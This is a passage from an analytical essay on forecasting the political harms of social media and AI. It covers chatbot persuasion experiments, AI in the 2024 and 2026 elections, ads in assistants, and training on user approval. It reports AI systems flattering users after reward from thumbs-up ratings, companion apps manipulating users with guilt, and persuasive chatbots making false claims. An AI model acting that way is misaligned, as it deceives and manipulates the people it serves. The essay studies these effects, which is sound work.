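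These results are weaker evidence of isolation than they seem. Most of the links Adamic and Glance counted probably came from blogrolls, the lists of favourite blogs that bloggers kept beside their posts, and people rarely include opponents in such lists. The researchers also left out moderate and independent blogs. The same year, Kelly and colleagues found that regulars in Usenet's political groups mostly replied to opponents, so a forecaster would have had reason to expect both separation and argument.

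Salganik, Dodds and Watts (2006), in *Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market*, studied what happens when people can see what others have chosen. They invited 14,341 people, mostly young Americans, to a website where they could listen to, rate and download 48 songs by unknown bands. The researchers randomly assigned a fifth of the visitors to a group that saw nothing about other people's choices. They divided the rest among eight separate "worlds", where visitors could see how often others in their world had downloaded each song. All the worlds began with the same songs and no downloads, so the researchers could see how differently the same market could develop.

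The researchers ran the experiment in two versions. One showed the songs in random order, and the other listed them from most to least downloaded. The researchers measured a song's success by its share of downloads, and unpredictability by the average difference in that share between pairs of worlds. If a song won 6, 2 and 1 percent of downloads in three worlds, the pairs would differ by 4, 5 and 1 points, for an average of 3.3.

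In both versions, downloads were spread less evenly across songs in each of the eight worlds than in the group without information, and a song's success was harder to predict. Both effects were larger when the page listed songs by popularity. The best songs rarely did badly and the worst rarely did well, but almost any other result was possible.

The comparison between the two versions is less reliable than the comparisons within each, because the versions ran one after the other with different kinds of visitors. Women and girls made up 36 percent of the participants in one and 74 percent in the other. Salganik and Watts (2009) found similar results with 2,930 people from a different population. *Social influence leads to the formation of diverse local trends* (2021) describes later experiments, including one in which a song or story's position in the list had twice the effect of information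 about its popularity, and a laboratory experiment that found no effect of social influence. A forecaster in 2010 could not have known these results.

The music experiment suggested that a popularity ranking would concentrate attention on a few posts. It did not involve anger or politics, so a forecaster still had to guess that hostile posts would often be among those few. danah boyd had offered an argument for this in 2009, but no measurements.

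### New evidence on media and political behaviour

In *The Fox News Effect*, DellaVigna and Kaplan (2006) treated the spread of Fox News, a conservative cable channel, as a natural experiment, because local cable companies added it at different times. The channel began in October 1996, and by 2000 it was available in about a fifth of the towns in their data. The version published in 2007 compared voting in 9,256 towns. After adjusting for each town's population and cable system and comparing towns in the same area, DellaVigna and Kaplan found that Fox News raised the Republican share of the presidential vote by 0.4 to 0.7 percentage points between 1996 and 2000. They estimated that this shifted about 200,000 votes nationwide.

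The estimated effect of Fox News depended on the method. A comparison without adjustments found no significant effect, and neither did an earlier draft that the economist Alan Krueger discussed in 2005. That draft counted small towns as heavily as large ones and included 289 towns where only some homes could get the channel. The later choices seem reasonable, and the arrival of Fox News did not predict changes in voting before the channel existed, as it might have if the towns had already been moving to the right. But a forecaster who followed this research would have believed in 2005 that Fox News had no effect and in 2006 that it did.

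The result showed that biased news could change votes, but not that it made politics more hostile or less truthful. The effect was smaller in towns with more cable channels, by about 0.19 points for every ten extra channels in one version of the analysis. This suggests that news sources have more influence, and might do more harm, when they have less competition.

Evidence from Rwanda pointed the same way, but the best of it was only just becoming available. *Propaganda and Conflict* (Yanagizawa 2009), a doctoral student's draft paper, compared villages with different reception of the radio station RTLM and used prosecutions to measure participation in the genocide. Yanagizawa presented it in Washington in February 2010 (Center for Global Development, *Propaganda and Conflict*, 2010). The final version (Yanagizawa-Drott 2014) attributed about 10 percent of the violence, or an estimated 51,000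 perpetrators, to the broadcasts. It also found that the station increased militia violence in neighbouring villages. A well-informed forecaster in 2010 could have known about the draft, but not the published estimate.

### 2010

By the end of 2010, Facebook had more than 500 million users and earned most of its revenue from advertising. Its engineers had also described EdgeRank, the formula that ordered its feed. The first two steps had therefore mostly happened. An early form of ranking was also in place, although the predictive models came later.

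The last two steps were still uncertain. Vosoughi and colleagues published their comparison of true and false stories on Twitter only in 2018. Facebook tested its message about voting during the November 2010 congressional elections, but the results came out in 2012. Survey researchers had measured hostility with feeling thermometers for decades, but political scientists did not widely discuss affective polarization until after 2012.

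### Multiplying the steps

The probabilities below are the author's illustration, not estimates that anyone made at the time. Each is the chance that a step would happen by 2020, assuming all the steps above it had happened.

| Step | 1999 (percent) | 2004 | 2010 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most adults in a large democracy join a network | 50 | 60 | 95 |
| Advertising pays for it | 60 | 80 | 95 |
| It ranks posts by predicted engagement | 20 | 30 | 80 |
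| Hostile political posts gain from the ranking | 50 | 50 | 70 |
| Political harm from this measurably occurs | 20 | 25 | 40 |
| **All five** | **0.6** | **1.8** | **20** |

The 2004 total is 0.6 × 0.8 × 0.3 × 0.5 × 0.25, or 1.8 percent. It changes in proportion to each probability, so if a forecaster had been 90 percent sure about ranking instead of 30 percent, the total would have tripled to 5.4 percent. The 2010 total depends mostly on the last step. It falls to about 5 percent if that step has a 10 percent chance, and rises to about 40 percent if it has an 80 percent chance.

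A forecaster who had not heard about Facebook's formula by 2010 would have kept the 2004 estimate for ranking and arrived at about 8 percent instead of 20. Learning how the company ordered its posts therefore mattered more than any small refinement of the other estimates.

It matters that each probability assumes the earlier steps have happened. Someone in 1999 might have put the chance that a network would rank posts by engagement at 10 percent. But a network with millions of posts a day has to choose which ones to show, and advertising gives it a reason to choose by engagement, so the probability should be higher once the first two steps have happened. Using 10 percent would underestimate the probability of the whole sequence.

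Even the 20 percent for 2010 was not clearly too low. The first four steps mostly happened, but the evidence on the fifth is still disputed.

### Why some harm was likelier than this harm

Each extra step makes a story less likely, but each alternative way for harm to happen raises the chance of some harm. The same arithmetic applies to risks that build up over time. *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics* (Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of an event with a 1 percent chance every year. If the years are independent, the chance that it happens at least once in a century is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or 63.4 percent.

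Suppose that a forecaster in 2004 listed four other ways an online service could do political damage by 2020:

- people forward false rumours by hand;
- extremists find one another and organize;
- a government or party floods a network with propaganda;
- a small group captures a source that many people trust.

If each of the four had a 20 percent chance and they were independent, the chance of at least one would be 1 − 0.8⁴, or 59 percent. The 1.8 percent chance of the detailed Facebook story is small by comparison.

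In reality the four are related, because each becomes more likely if large numbers of people go online to communicate. Suppose that none could happen without the first step in the table, which had a 60 percent chance. Each would then have a one-in-three chance if that step happened, and the chance of at least one would be 0.6 × (1 − (2/3)⁴), or about 48 percent. This is lower than 59 percent but still much higher than 1.8 percent.

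All four of these later happened to some extent, so hindsight may have influenced the list. A forecaster in 2004 might have chosen others, such as attacks on the power grid, but would still have found that several moderate risks add up to a large one. A broad forecast is harder to check, though. Open Philanthropy's *How accurate do long-range (≥10yr) forecasts tend to be*, a review of old forecasts, notes that imprecise wording is often a bigger problem for long-range forecasts than for short ones. "Some harm" would need a definition, such as at least ten deaths that courts or researchers link to messages on one service.

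### How well people can make such forecasts

The psychologist Philip Tetlock spent years collecting political forecasts from experts and scoring them. According to Collins, in *Tetlock's Expert Political Judgment*, the experts in Tetlock's 2005 book *Expert Political Judgment* did barely better than someone who gave each of three possible outcomes an equal chance. But they did much better than undergraduates. Cato Unbound's *About this Issue* adds that the more accurate experts were "foxes", who drew on many ideas, while "hedgehogs", who relied on one big idea, were overconfident. A forecaster in 2010 could have learned from this to distrust anyone who explained the internet's future with a single principle.

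Those forecasts mostly looked no more than five years ahead. Tetlock and colleagues also scored forecasts he had collected in 1988 and 1997 that looked up to 25 years ahead. The forecasters estimated the chance that particular countries would openly become nuclear powers and, in 1997, that particular borders would change. The researchers measured error with the Brier score, the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. A forecast of 90 percent scores 0.01 if the event happens and 0.81 if it does not, so lower is better.

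Specialists in nuclear weapons had an average error of 0.034 on the nuclear questions, compared with 0.057 for other forecasters. Specialists in border disputes did no better than other forecasters on the border questions (0.097 against 0.092). Errors also grew with time about 2.5 times as fast on the border questions as on the nuclear ones. There were only 13 forecasters in 1988 and 34 in 1997, and the researchers picked slow-moving subjects to give the forecasters a fair chance. The results therefore show only that forecasts over decades can sometimes work.

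The steps in the table probably also differ in how predictable they are. Facebook's growth and its advertising business took years of visible preparation, as building a nuclear weapon does. How voters will respond to a new kind of feed seems harder to predict, perhaps more like whether a border dispute will turn into a war.

The Forecasting Collaborative, a project that the psychologist Igor Grossmann founded in 2020, ran a closer test of social forecasting. In a study published in 2023 as *Insights into the accuracy of social scientists' forecasts of societal change*, it asked 86 teams of scientists to predict monthly changes in 12 measures over the next year, including racial bias, life satisfaction and political polarization in the United States. It compared their predictions with those of three simple methods: the historical average, a random walk and a straight line through past data.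 The scientists beat all three on only one of the 12 measures. Six months later, 120 teams with more recent data beat all three on five.

The project measured polarization as the gap between Republicans' and Democrats' approval ratings. In the first round, the scientists predicted it somewhat better than the average of the simple methods. In the second, their average error was about twice that of a straight-line projection. Teams did better if they used past data, kept their models simple or had published research on the subject, but their confidence was unrelated to their accuracy. These results suggest that a forecaster should begin with the existing trend, although the pandemic made that year unusual and a one-year forecast is different from a twenty-year one.

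Americans' ratings of the opposing party had long been falling, so a forecaster could have predicted more partisan hostility by extending the trend, without considering the internet. A forecaster who claimed that platforms would make hostility worse therefore needed to say how much faster ratings would fall than the trend implied.

### Could hindsight explain all this?

The person who chose the steps and probabilities knew what had happened. Using only dated evidence reduces hindsight bias but may not remove it. The Forecasting Collaborative also points out that someone "predicting" the past knows about many surrounding events, so the exercise mainly tests explanations.

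However, hindsight tends to make the probabilities too high. If the true figures for 1999 and 2004 were lower, the detailed story was even less likely than the table suggests, which strengthens the conclusion that nobody could have predicted it with confidence. Hindsight is a bigger problem for the 2010 figure. If knowing the outcome doubled the estimates for the last two steps, the correct total would be about 5 percent instead of 20.

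In hindsight, people may also remember only the good warnings. The surveys of experts help because they recorded bad ones too, such as the 2004 prediction of a devastating attack.

The music experiment gives another reason for caution. Salganik and colleagues wrote that when people influence one another, the characteristics of success "will seem predictable in retrospect". Anyone who saw only one world could find reasons why its most popular song had won, although a different song might have won in another world. Similarly, people can now explain why Facebook won, but a forecaster at the end of 2004 could not have named it, because it had only about a million users and Friendster and MySpace were both larger. By 2010 naming it was easy, which also fits the music experiment. *Predictability and Prediction for an Experimental Cultural Market* (2009) used the experiment's data to show that the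 winners could be identified very early once people had started downloading.

In 1999 and 2004, a forecaster also could not have known the date, because it depended on decisions that a few people at a few companies had not yet made. The News Feed and the Like button, for example, could have come years later or taken another form.

A forecaster could have predicted more about how the harm would happen. By 2004 there was good reason to expect that an open network would help extremists organize and let rumours spread. By 2010 there was also good reason to expect that ranking by popularity would concentrate attention and that advertising would reward companies for holding people's attention. Research on Fox News and Rwanda also suggested by then that the danger would be greatest where people had few other sources of news, as was later the case in Myanmar.

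The size of the effect was the hardest part to predict. A forecaster in 2010 could not have known from the available evidence whether a ranked feed would widen the average thermometer gap by one point or ten.

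## Forecasts of AI's effect on elections, and what happened

The best-known forecast about AI and politics was for a specific year, unlike most early warnings about the internet. Many experts expected AI-generated falsehoods to mislead voters in 2024, when the United States, India, Britain and dozens of other countries held national elections.

### The predictions

The worry about AI's effect on elections began before chatbots were popular. In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model that could continue a passage of text in a similar style. The company released only a small version at first because it feared people would use the full model to write misleading news stories, impersonate others and send spam. It released larger versions in stages and the full model that November, when it reported no strong evidence of misuse. Much more capable models have since become public, so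 the nine-month delay could at most have postponed a surge in fake news stories.

In January 2024 the World Economic Forum ranked misinformation and disinformation as the most severe global risk of the next two years, based on a survey of about 1,500 experts. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *We Looked at 78 Election Deepfakes* quotes the Forum's warning that AI was spreading distorted information that "could destabilize societies". (Deepfakes are realistic fake images, recordings or videos of real people.) In a survey of 2,778 AI researchers in late 2023, 86 percent thought the spread of false information deserved substantial or extreme concern. A Pew survey published in September 2024 found that 57 percent of Americans were extremely or very concerned that people would use AI to spread misleading information about the presidential election.

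These figures are hard to score as forecasts because they measure concern, and a person can reasonably be very concerned about something that has a 5 percent chance of happening. None of the surveys asked how many votes AI would change or how far trust in elections would fall.

Felix Simon, Sacha Altay and Hugo Mercier argued in October 2023 that the fears were overblown. They thought extra falsehoods would have little effect because people already had access to far more than they wanted to read. They also expected better fakes to matter little, because anyone could already mislead people with ordinary editing software or a real photo and a false caption. They doubted that personalized messages would persuade people much better than general ones. Unlike the surveys, their argument included reasons for its prediction.

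### The elections of 2024

Two days before New Hampshire's presidential primary in January 2024, voters received phone calls in which an AI-generated copy of Joe Biden's voice discouraged them from voting. A New Orleans street magician made the recording in 20 minutes for $1, according to PolitiFact's *Not the AI election*, and the political consultant who hired him faced a $6 million fine. The call stood out partly because nobody repeated it. Two of the main falsehoods in the weeks before election day were that immigrants were eating people's pets and that the federal government was mishandling hurricane relief. Bruce Schneier, who teaches public policy at Harvard, told PolitiFact that AI had not driven the spread of either claim.

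The Knight First Amendment Institute's review covered 78 uses of AI in elections around the world, which the magazine WIRED had collected during 2024. The reviewers identified the purpose of each use and estimated what similar content would have cost without AI. Half of the uses were not deceptive, and the deceptive ones would have been cheap to make by other means, according to a summary quoted in Schneier's *Deepfakes and the 2024 US Election*. The reviewers had predicted before the elections that AI would not cause a misinformation crisis, so they had a reason to favour this conclusion. WIRED could also collect only cases that somebody had noticed, so the review left out any fakes that went undetected.

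By May 2024, researchers at the Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for AI, had found signs of AI-enabled interference in 19 of 112 national elections held since January 2023 or due in 2024. They found no clear sign that it had changed a result compared with what the polls suggested, but polls are often wrong by several points, so this comparison could have detected only a large effect. The researchers later counted 16 viral cases in the British general election and 11 in the French and European Parliament elections combined.

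Romania had the most serious election disruption of 2024. In November, Călin Georgescu, a far-right candidate who had polled poorly, won the first round of the presidential election with about 23 percent of the vote. The Constitutional Court annulled the result on 6 December, two days before the runoff. Intelligence documents declassified by the president described about 25,000 coordinated TikTok accounts, paid influencers and campaign spending that Georgescu had not declared. AI-generated images and voices were not central to the case. The accounts used TikTok's recommendations to reach a national audience, which they could have done with videos made entirely by people. Nobody has published an estimate of how many votes the campaign changed.

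Most of this evidence concerns deception. Daniel Schiff, who studies political deepfakes, told PolitiFact that they had seemed quite effective at stirring up partisan hostility. A viewer can know that a video of a politician is fake and still like that politician less afterwards. Researchers who looked only for people fooled by fakes would have missed any such effect.

### Experiments on persuasion by chatbots

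The forecasts for 2024 were mostly about content that people see or hear once. In December 2025, two teams published evidence that conversations with AI can change political opinions much more.

The larger study is *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, *Science*, 2025). In three experiments, 76,977 British adults each chatted with one of 19 language models, which had instructions to argue for a particular position on one of 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement with statements on the issue from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation, which lasted nine minutes on average. The researchers compared their answers with those of people who had no such conversation.

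The average conversation moved people 9.4 points towards the model's position. A conversation with GPT-4.5 moved people about 52 percent further than a 200-word message written by the same model (roughly 10.5 points compared with 7). When the researchers contacted some participants a month later, 36 to 42 percent of the effect of GPT-4o conversations remained.

The researchers also tested what made a model more persuasive.

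| Change | Extra shift in opinion (points) |
|---|---|
| A newer version of GPT-4o instead of an older one of similar size | 3.5 |
| A reward model added to open models | 2.3 |
| An instruction to use facts and evidence, instead of simply to persuade | 2.3 |
| Ten times as much computing power in a model's initial training | 1.6 |
| Personal information about the participant | 0.4 |

The reward model was a second AI, trained on 56,283 earlier conversations to predict how much each reply would change a person's mind. At every turn the chatbot wrote at least 12 replies and sent the one predicted to persuade most. This raised the effect of a small open model from about 6 points to 9, which matched a much larger commercial model. A group with little money could therefore build a persuasive chatbot without depending on a large AI company or being bound by its safeguards.

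Models persuaded people mainly by giving them information. Each additional fact-checkable claim was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion. But models that made more claims also got more of them wrong. When the newer GPT-4o was told to rely on facts and evidence, 62 percent of its claims were accurate, compared with 78 percent under other instructions. The most persuasive combination of model, training and instructions would move people by an estimated 15.9 points. Such a chatbot made about 22 claims per conversation, and 30 percent of them were inaccurate, so a person would hear six or seven false claims instead of the usual one.

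The false claims were probably a side effect. When the researchers told one model to invent information, its share of inaccurate claims rose but it did not become more persuasive. "It's not like lies are more compelling than truth," David Rand, who worked on both studies, said in Science News' *Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters*. The chatbots likely made false claims because they had to produce many arguments and ran out of good ones.

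In *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues* (*Nature*, 2025), Lin, Czarnek and colleagues tested AI persuasion in the 2024 American presidential election, a Massachusetts ballot measure on psychedelic drugs, and the 2025 Canadian and Polish elections. In the three national studies, more than 2,300 Americans, 1,530 Canadians and 2,118 Poles each chatted with a model that argued for one of the candidates. In the United States, a conversation of about six minutes moved support for a candidate by nearly 4 points on a 100-point scale, according to PsyPost's *AI can change political opinions*. Opposition voters in Canada and Poland shifted by about 10 points. Roughly a third of the effect remained more than a month later. By comparison, political advertising changes vote choice by less than one percentage point, according to *AI chatbots can persuade voters*, *Nature*'s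 commentary on the two studies.

The two measures are not equivalent, because a person can rate a candidate 4 points higher and still vote for the opponent. The participants also knew that the AI would try to persuade them (Nature Asia, 2025), and researchers had recruited them to talk to it. Hackenburg and colleagues doubt that many people would choose to have long, dense political conversations. Simon, Altay and Mercier were right that personalization would add little, but they focused mostly on content people read or watch, so they did not anticipate how much conversation would add.

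Two later papers extend the laboratory findings. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) examines behaviour rather than opinions, and *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) reports that AI was more persuasive than skilled humans in written conversations.

### The American midterms of 2026

The large volume of AI content that forecasters had expected in 2024 arrived two years later, mostly as paid advertising. Campaigns spent $187 million promoting AI-generated ads in the 2026 midterms, more than 3,000 times as much as in the 2024 cycle (Deck, 2026, *Political campaigns spent $187 million promoting AI-generated ads in the 2026 midterms*), which implies a 2024 total of no more than about $62,000. Republican-affiliated groups were responsible for 90 percent of the ads. In October, Rogelberg (2026, *Political campaigns have poured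 $137 million on AI-made ads*) reported that more than 70 percent of AI campaign videos did not disclose that they used AI.

These totals include ads with AI-generated backgrounds as well as deepfakes in which a candidate appears to say something they never said. The Wesleyan Media Project's *Majority of Ads and Spending Are Pro-Republican* (2026) reports 33 ads identified by May and 164 by early September. The project found them by following news reports, searching for ads with an AI disclaimer and watching for AI visuals, and it describes its count as too low.

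AI-generated ads did not sway voters, according to *AI-generated political ads didn't sway voters but they're probably not going anywhere* (Javaid, 2026). James Talarico, a Democrat and one of the most deepfaked candidates, won the Senate race in Texas, and Republicans had heavy losses across the country. These results are good evidence against a huge effect, but they cannot rule out a small one. American voters usually turn against the president's party in midterms, and Talarico might have won by more without the fakes. If ads of any kind shift the vote by less than a point, election results will not show whether AI made them slightly more or less persuasive.

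Chatbots had little opportunity to persuade voters. Only 8 percent of American adults said they had used one for information about the election, according to a Pew survey cited in *What We Now Know About AI and Elections* (Bode and Groome, 2026). Most political questions to chatbots were about facts, such as the date of the election, rather than whom to support. If that entire 8 percent had instead had a conversation that moved them 4 points towards the same candidate, as in the American experiment, the average for all adults would have moved by 0.32 points (0.08 × 4), and about 0.1 points would have remained a month later. The average shift would be much larger if most people talked politics with a chatbot every week.

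In one audit that Bode and Groome describe, chatbots' answers about who could vote and when, where and how to do so were accurate about 92 to 95 percent of the time, though less often in Spanish. That is good for a general-purpose product, but a mistake about a voting deadline can keep someone from voting.

### Scoring a scenario from 2021

The most detailed early forecast came from Daniel Kokotajlo, then at the Center on Long-Term Risk, a research group. In August 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT, he published *What 2026 looks like*, a year-by-year story in which each year follows from the one before. He warned that he expected events to diverge from it quickly. The table covers only the story's claims about politics and chatbots.

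| Claim | What had happened by late 2026 | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| By 2024, governments and campaigns use AI to spread propaganda on a large scale | Little in 2024, heavy spending on AI ads in 2026 | Late, with no sign of a large effect |
| They train models on people's reactions so that content shifts opinion | Hackenburg and colleagues did this in experiments, but nobody has shown a platform or campaign doing it at scale | Technically right, use unproven |
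| Platforms censor more and more, using AI | Meta ended its American fact-checking programme in 2025 | Wrong direction in the United States |
| The internet splits into left-wing, right-wing, Chinese and Russian territories, and most people stay in one | Bluesky and Truth Social each attract mostly one side, but many left-wing users remain on X | Mostly wrong for the West |
| Regulation of AI propaganda is patchy and poorly enforced | The United States has no federal law on AI in elections | Mostly right |
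| Hundreds of millions of people talk regularly to chatbots | Billions, by Kokotajlo's own estimate | Right, but too low |
| Companies train chatbots to move users towards approved opinions | No good evidence of deliberate steering | Unproven |

Kokotajlo reviewed the forecast with Collier (2026), in *Before he wrote AI 2027, he predicted the world in 2026*, and said he had "basically missed" on propaganda. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* also lists this among the scenario's mistakes. But he is uncertain how wrong he was, because people who run networks of fake accounts do not publish their results. He thinks one cause may have been his political assumptions in 2021, when large technology companies seemed to be on the left and were removing more and more posts. He extended that trend and added a right-wing reaction to it. Instead, many of the companies stopped, and some began supporting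 Donald Trump.

The forecasts of technology did better. Kokotajlo correctly expected companies to turn language models into popular chatbots, then into assistants that could act for their users. Wise found the same pattern in much older predictions, and Kokotajlo's case shows one reason for it. He could work out the next step for a language model from the existing technology, but the behaviour of platforms depended on who would buy Twitter and who would win the 2024 election. (His story mentions the election of Kamala Harris.)

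### The kind of error

The forecasts for 2024 erred mainly by overestimating the harm. Fakes appeared in many elections, as predicted, but no one has found a national result that they changed. The best explanation still seems to be the one Simon, Altay and Mercier gave in advance. Falsehoods were already easy to make, so making them easier did not remove the main obstacle, which was getting people to pay attention to them and believe them.

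Part of the forecast was also early. A prediction that campaigns would use AI heavily by 2026 would have been right. Republican strategists told Javaid that campaigns are still learning how to use it, so the effects may grow, but a forecast can't be proven wrong if forecasters keep pushing back its date.

The forecasters may also have worried about the wrong harm. They concentrated on fake images and recordings, while the experiments found much larger effects from conversations, which often used mostly accurate information. But the evidence for this harm comes from experiments, and there was no sign in the midterms that it had reached many voters.

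Prevention probably explains only a small part of the gap. Companies and governments did respond to the warnings, and American regulators banned AI voices in unsolicited robocalls within weeks of the fake Biden call. But *LLMs Are Still Making Election Deepfakes Just Days Before the US Midterms* (Ahmed, 2026) reports that chatbots were still making false election images in October 2026 and that most could not recognize AI-generated media, even their own, though they consistently rejected election conspiracy theories. OpenAI stopped an Iranian operation that tried to place almost 100 invented news stories in outlets around the world, but only after real outlets had published some. If safeguards had been the main reason 2024 was calm, these failures should have led to much more damage.

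Nobody has properly tested the prediction that voters will stop trusting genuine evidence. Experts raised it again before the midterms (Walker, 2026, *AI is making it harder to trust your own eyes this election*), and election officials told researchers they feared a loss of public trust. In their later report, *Don't Panic Yet*, Simon and Altay argue that alarm about AI could itself reduce trust in elections and satisfaction with democracy. Researchers who find a fall in trust will therefore have to separate the effect of AI fakes from the effect of years of warnings about them.

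## AI assistants: forecasting from design and funding

AI assistants, the language-model products that answer, advise or act for a user in conversation, already have more users than Facebook had in 2010. The most useful thing a forecaster could have learned about Facebook that year was how it ordered posts in the feed. Assistants have no feed, so the nearest equivalent is how a company trains them to answer and who pays for the answers.

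### Audience and advertising

More than 1.2 billion people use ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Ads expands to 26 new countries* (2026). Google's Gemini app passed a billion monthly users in October 2026, as Rijo (2026) reports in *Gemini app gains 350m users in a year to pass 1bn*. But users cannot contact one another through these assistants, so in that respect ChatGPT is closer to Wikipedia than to WhatsApp or Twitter.

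OpenAI began testing ads in ChatGPT in the United States in February 2026. Adults see them on the free version and on a low-cost subscription called Go, but Plus and Pro subscribers do not, according to OpenAI's *Testing ads in ChatGPT* (2026). Free users can turn the ads off if they accept fewer messages a day. Annualized ad revenue, which is recent revenue projected over 12 months, was about $100 million at the start of April, according to The Next Web (2026), and $1 billion by the end of August, according to OpenAI's *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026). It was $2 billion before the holidays and $3 billion after the Cyber Monday sales, but it may fall back, according to EconoTimes' *Sarah Friar Says ChatGPT Ads Reached $3 Billion Annualized Run Rate* (2026). Even $3 billion is only about $2.50 a year for each weekly user.

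Ads in ChatGPT appear below the answers. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Keeps ChatGPT Ads Outside Its Answer Generation System* (2026), a separate system selects them, using a language model that picks candidates based on the conversation. The help page *Ads in ChatGPT* describes the final choice as a relevance-weighted, second-price auction. Such an auction usually multiplies each advertiser's bid by a relevance score, and the winner pays just enough to beat the runner-up. Suppose someone asks for dinner ideas, and a meal-kit company with a relevance score of 0.5 bids $4 a click, while a car insurer with a score of 0.2 bids $5. The meal-kit company wins by 2.0 to 1.0 and pays $2 for a click, because $2 × 0.5 equals the insurer's 1.0.

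ChatGPT's advertising rewards a different kind of use from Facebook's feed. Someone who scrolled angrily through political posts for an hour on Facebook saw ads the whole time. ChatGPT's ads earn most when the user is about to buy something. OpenAI's *Ad policies* (2026) also ban political ads and keep other ads away from political advocacy and persuasion, so a heated argument about a candidate earns no advertising revenue directly. It could still earn revenue indirectly if it brought the user back the next day to ask about a product.

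OpenAI can change these rules at any time, and it revised them seven times between April and November 2026. In April it stopped blocking ads by default beside medical, legal and financial advice. Months later, its February announcement still ruled out ads near health topics, as Search Engine Journal's *OpenAI Allows Some Health & Finance Ads In ChatGPT* (2026) pointed out. The same article reports that SE Ranking, which sells ad tracking, found ads on 26 percent of 50,006 commercial prompts it tested in July. The share was 29 percent for prompts SE Ranking filed under news and politics, but many of those were about newspaper subscriptions, so the figure does not show that OpenAI broke its own rule.

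Anthropic keeps conversations with its assistant, Claude, free of ads and ran Super Bowl commercials saying so, according to *ChatGPT begins testing ads while keeping answers independent and conversations private*, a newsletter report. Microsoft's Copilot has carried ads since 2023, when it was called Bing Chat. Google has tested ads in AI Mode, the conversational version of its search engine, and in December 2026 it was hiring a director to build them into the Gemini app, as Horne (2026) reports in *Google Gemini job listing details plans for ads based on chat context*. Since December 2025, Meta has used people's conversations with its assistant to choose their ads on Facebook and Instagram, excluding conversations about politics, religion and health.

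The ad format most likely to matter for politics is a sponsored agent that talks with users. In September 2026 OpenAI began testing business-sponsored agents with some American advertisers, according to a Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *OpenAI将ChatGPT广告扩展至26个新市场* (2026). The Next Web had warned in April that conversational ads could blur the line between paid and ordinary content. A campaign would gain a lot from sponsoring such an agent, since conversations with chatbots change political opinions more than written messages do. The ban on political ads prevents this for now, and OpenAI's *Political Campaigning Restrictions* also forbids using its products to produce campaign messages at scale.

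### Training on approval

Companies train assistants partly on people's judgements. In the standard method, people compare two answers to the same question, and a second model learns from their choices to predict which answer a person will prefer. The company then adjusts the assistant until its answers score higher. Training uses predicted approval much as a feed uses predicted clicks and comments, but a feed only chooses among posts that people have already written, whereas training changes what the assistant writes.

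People like to hear that they are right, so rewarding approval risks favoring flattery over accuracy. Suppose a company scores each answer as its accuracy plus a weight times its chance of a thumbs-up. A candid answer has an accuracy of 0.9 and a 50 percent chance of a thumbs-up, and a flattering one has an accuracy of 0.7 and an 80 percent chance. The flattering answer scores higher if the weight exceeds about 0.67.

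In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's main model, that praised bad ideas and encouraged users' anger and doubts. OpenAI began withdrawing it three days later. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company said it had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which weakened the main signal that had kept flattery in check. Users in small-scale trials had liked the update. Some expert testers had thought its behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for flattery and released it anyway.

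Milder flattery is common. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), Cheng, Lee and colleagues found that 11 leading models approved of users' actions about 50 percent more often than other people did. In their experiments with 1,604 people, participants who got flattering advice about a personal conflict became more convinced that they were right and less willing to make amends, yet they trusted the advice more.

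The most relevant study for politics is *Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence* (2025), in which Steve Rathje and others ran three experiments with 3,285 people on four political topics. Short conversations with a flattering chatbot made people's opinions more extreme and more certain, and a chatbot that disagreed with them had the opposite effect. People preferred the flattering chatbot and thought it was unbiased. The study doesn't show that flattery raises affective polarization, because it tested only single conversations and because an extreme opinion on gun control is different from dislike of the other party.

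Attachment can also drive use. For *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (2025), Julian De Freitas and colleagues examined 1,200 farewells that users sent to popular companion apps, which simulate a friend or partner. In 37 percent of cases the app replied with a manipulative message, such as an appeal to guilt. In experiments, people who got such replies sent up to 14 times as many messages after saying goodbye. Companies that make general-purpose assistants have less reason to do this, since most people use those assistants for tasks. OpenAI estimated in October 2025 that about 0.15 percent of ChatGPT's weekly users showed signs of heightened emotional attachment to it. With ChatGPT's current number of users, that would be 1.8 million people. Nobody has tested whether these users are easier to persuade about politics.

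### Private conversations, few suppliers and agents

An AI assistant's answer reaches one person and spreads only if that person shares it elsewhere. In September 2025, OpenAI tried to give AI output a wider audience with the Sora app, a feed of short AI-made videos that users could share and remix. Meta opened a similar feed, Vibes, the same month. Sora had a million downloads in under five days, but OpenAI announced its closure in March 2026. The company wanted to concentrate on its main products, so the closure is weak evidence of whether people want such feeds.

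Conversations with AI assistants have no audience, which avoids some of the harms that platforms caused. Politicians cannot learn from ChatGPT which insults spread best, and users do not perform for followers there. But privacy also makes false claims harder to correct. On Twitter an opponent can reply to a false claim, and on Wikipedia an editor can delete one. If an assistant tells a user something false about a candidate, nobody else sees it, much as outsiders cannot see a message in a family WhatsApp group.

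A few companies supply most of the answers, so a single mistake can reach hundreds of millions of people in a day, as the GPT-4o update did. This concentration also let OpenAI withdraw the update within days, whereas nobody could have withdrawn the rumours on WhatsApp. The closest parallel among the platforms is the captured Croatian Wikipedia, but an assistant's owner controls the answers on far more subjects, and readers have no public history of changes to inspect.

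Assistants can also act for their users, which none of the six platforms could do. OpenAI's personal agents, called Dots, can browse the web, send email and make purchases through accounts the user connects. Fortune reported in December 2026 that OpenAI had opened them to subscribers who pay $20 a month. Meta has a competing agent, Muse. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, said in October that more than 10 million people in the United States and Canada had set up accounts in a month and a half, according to the broadcaster CNA.

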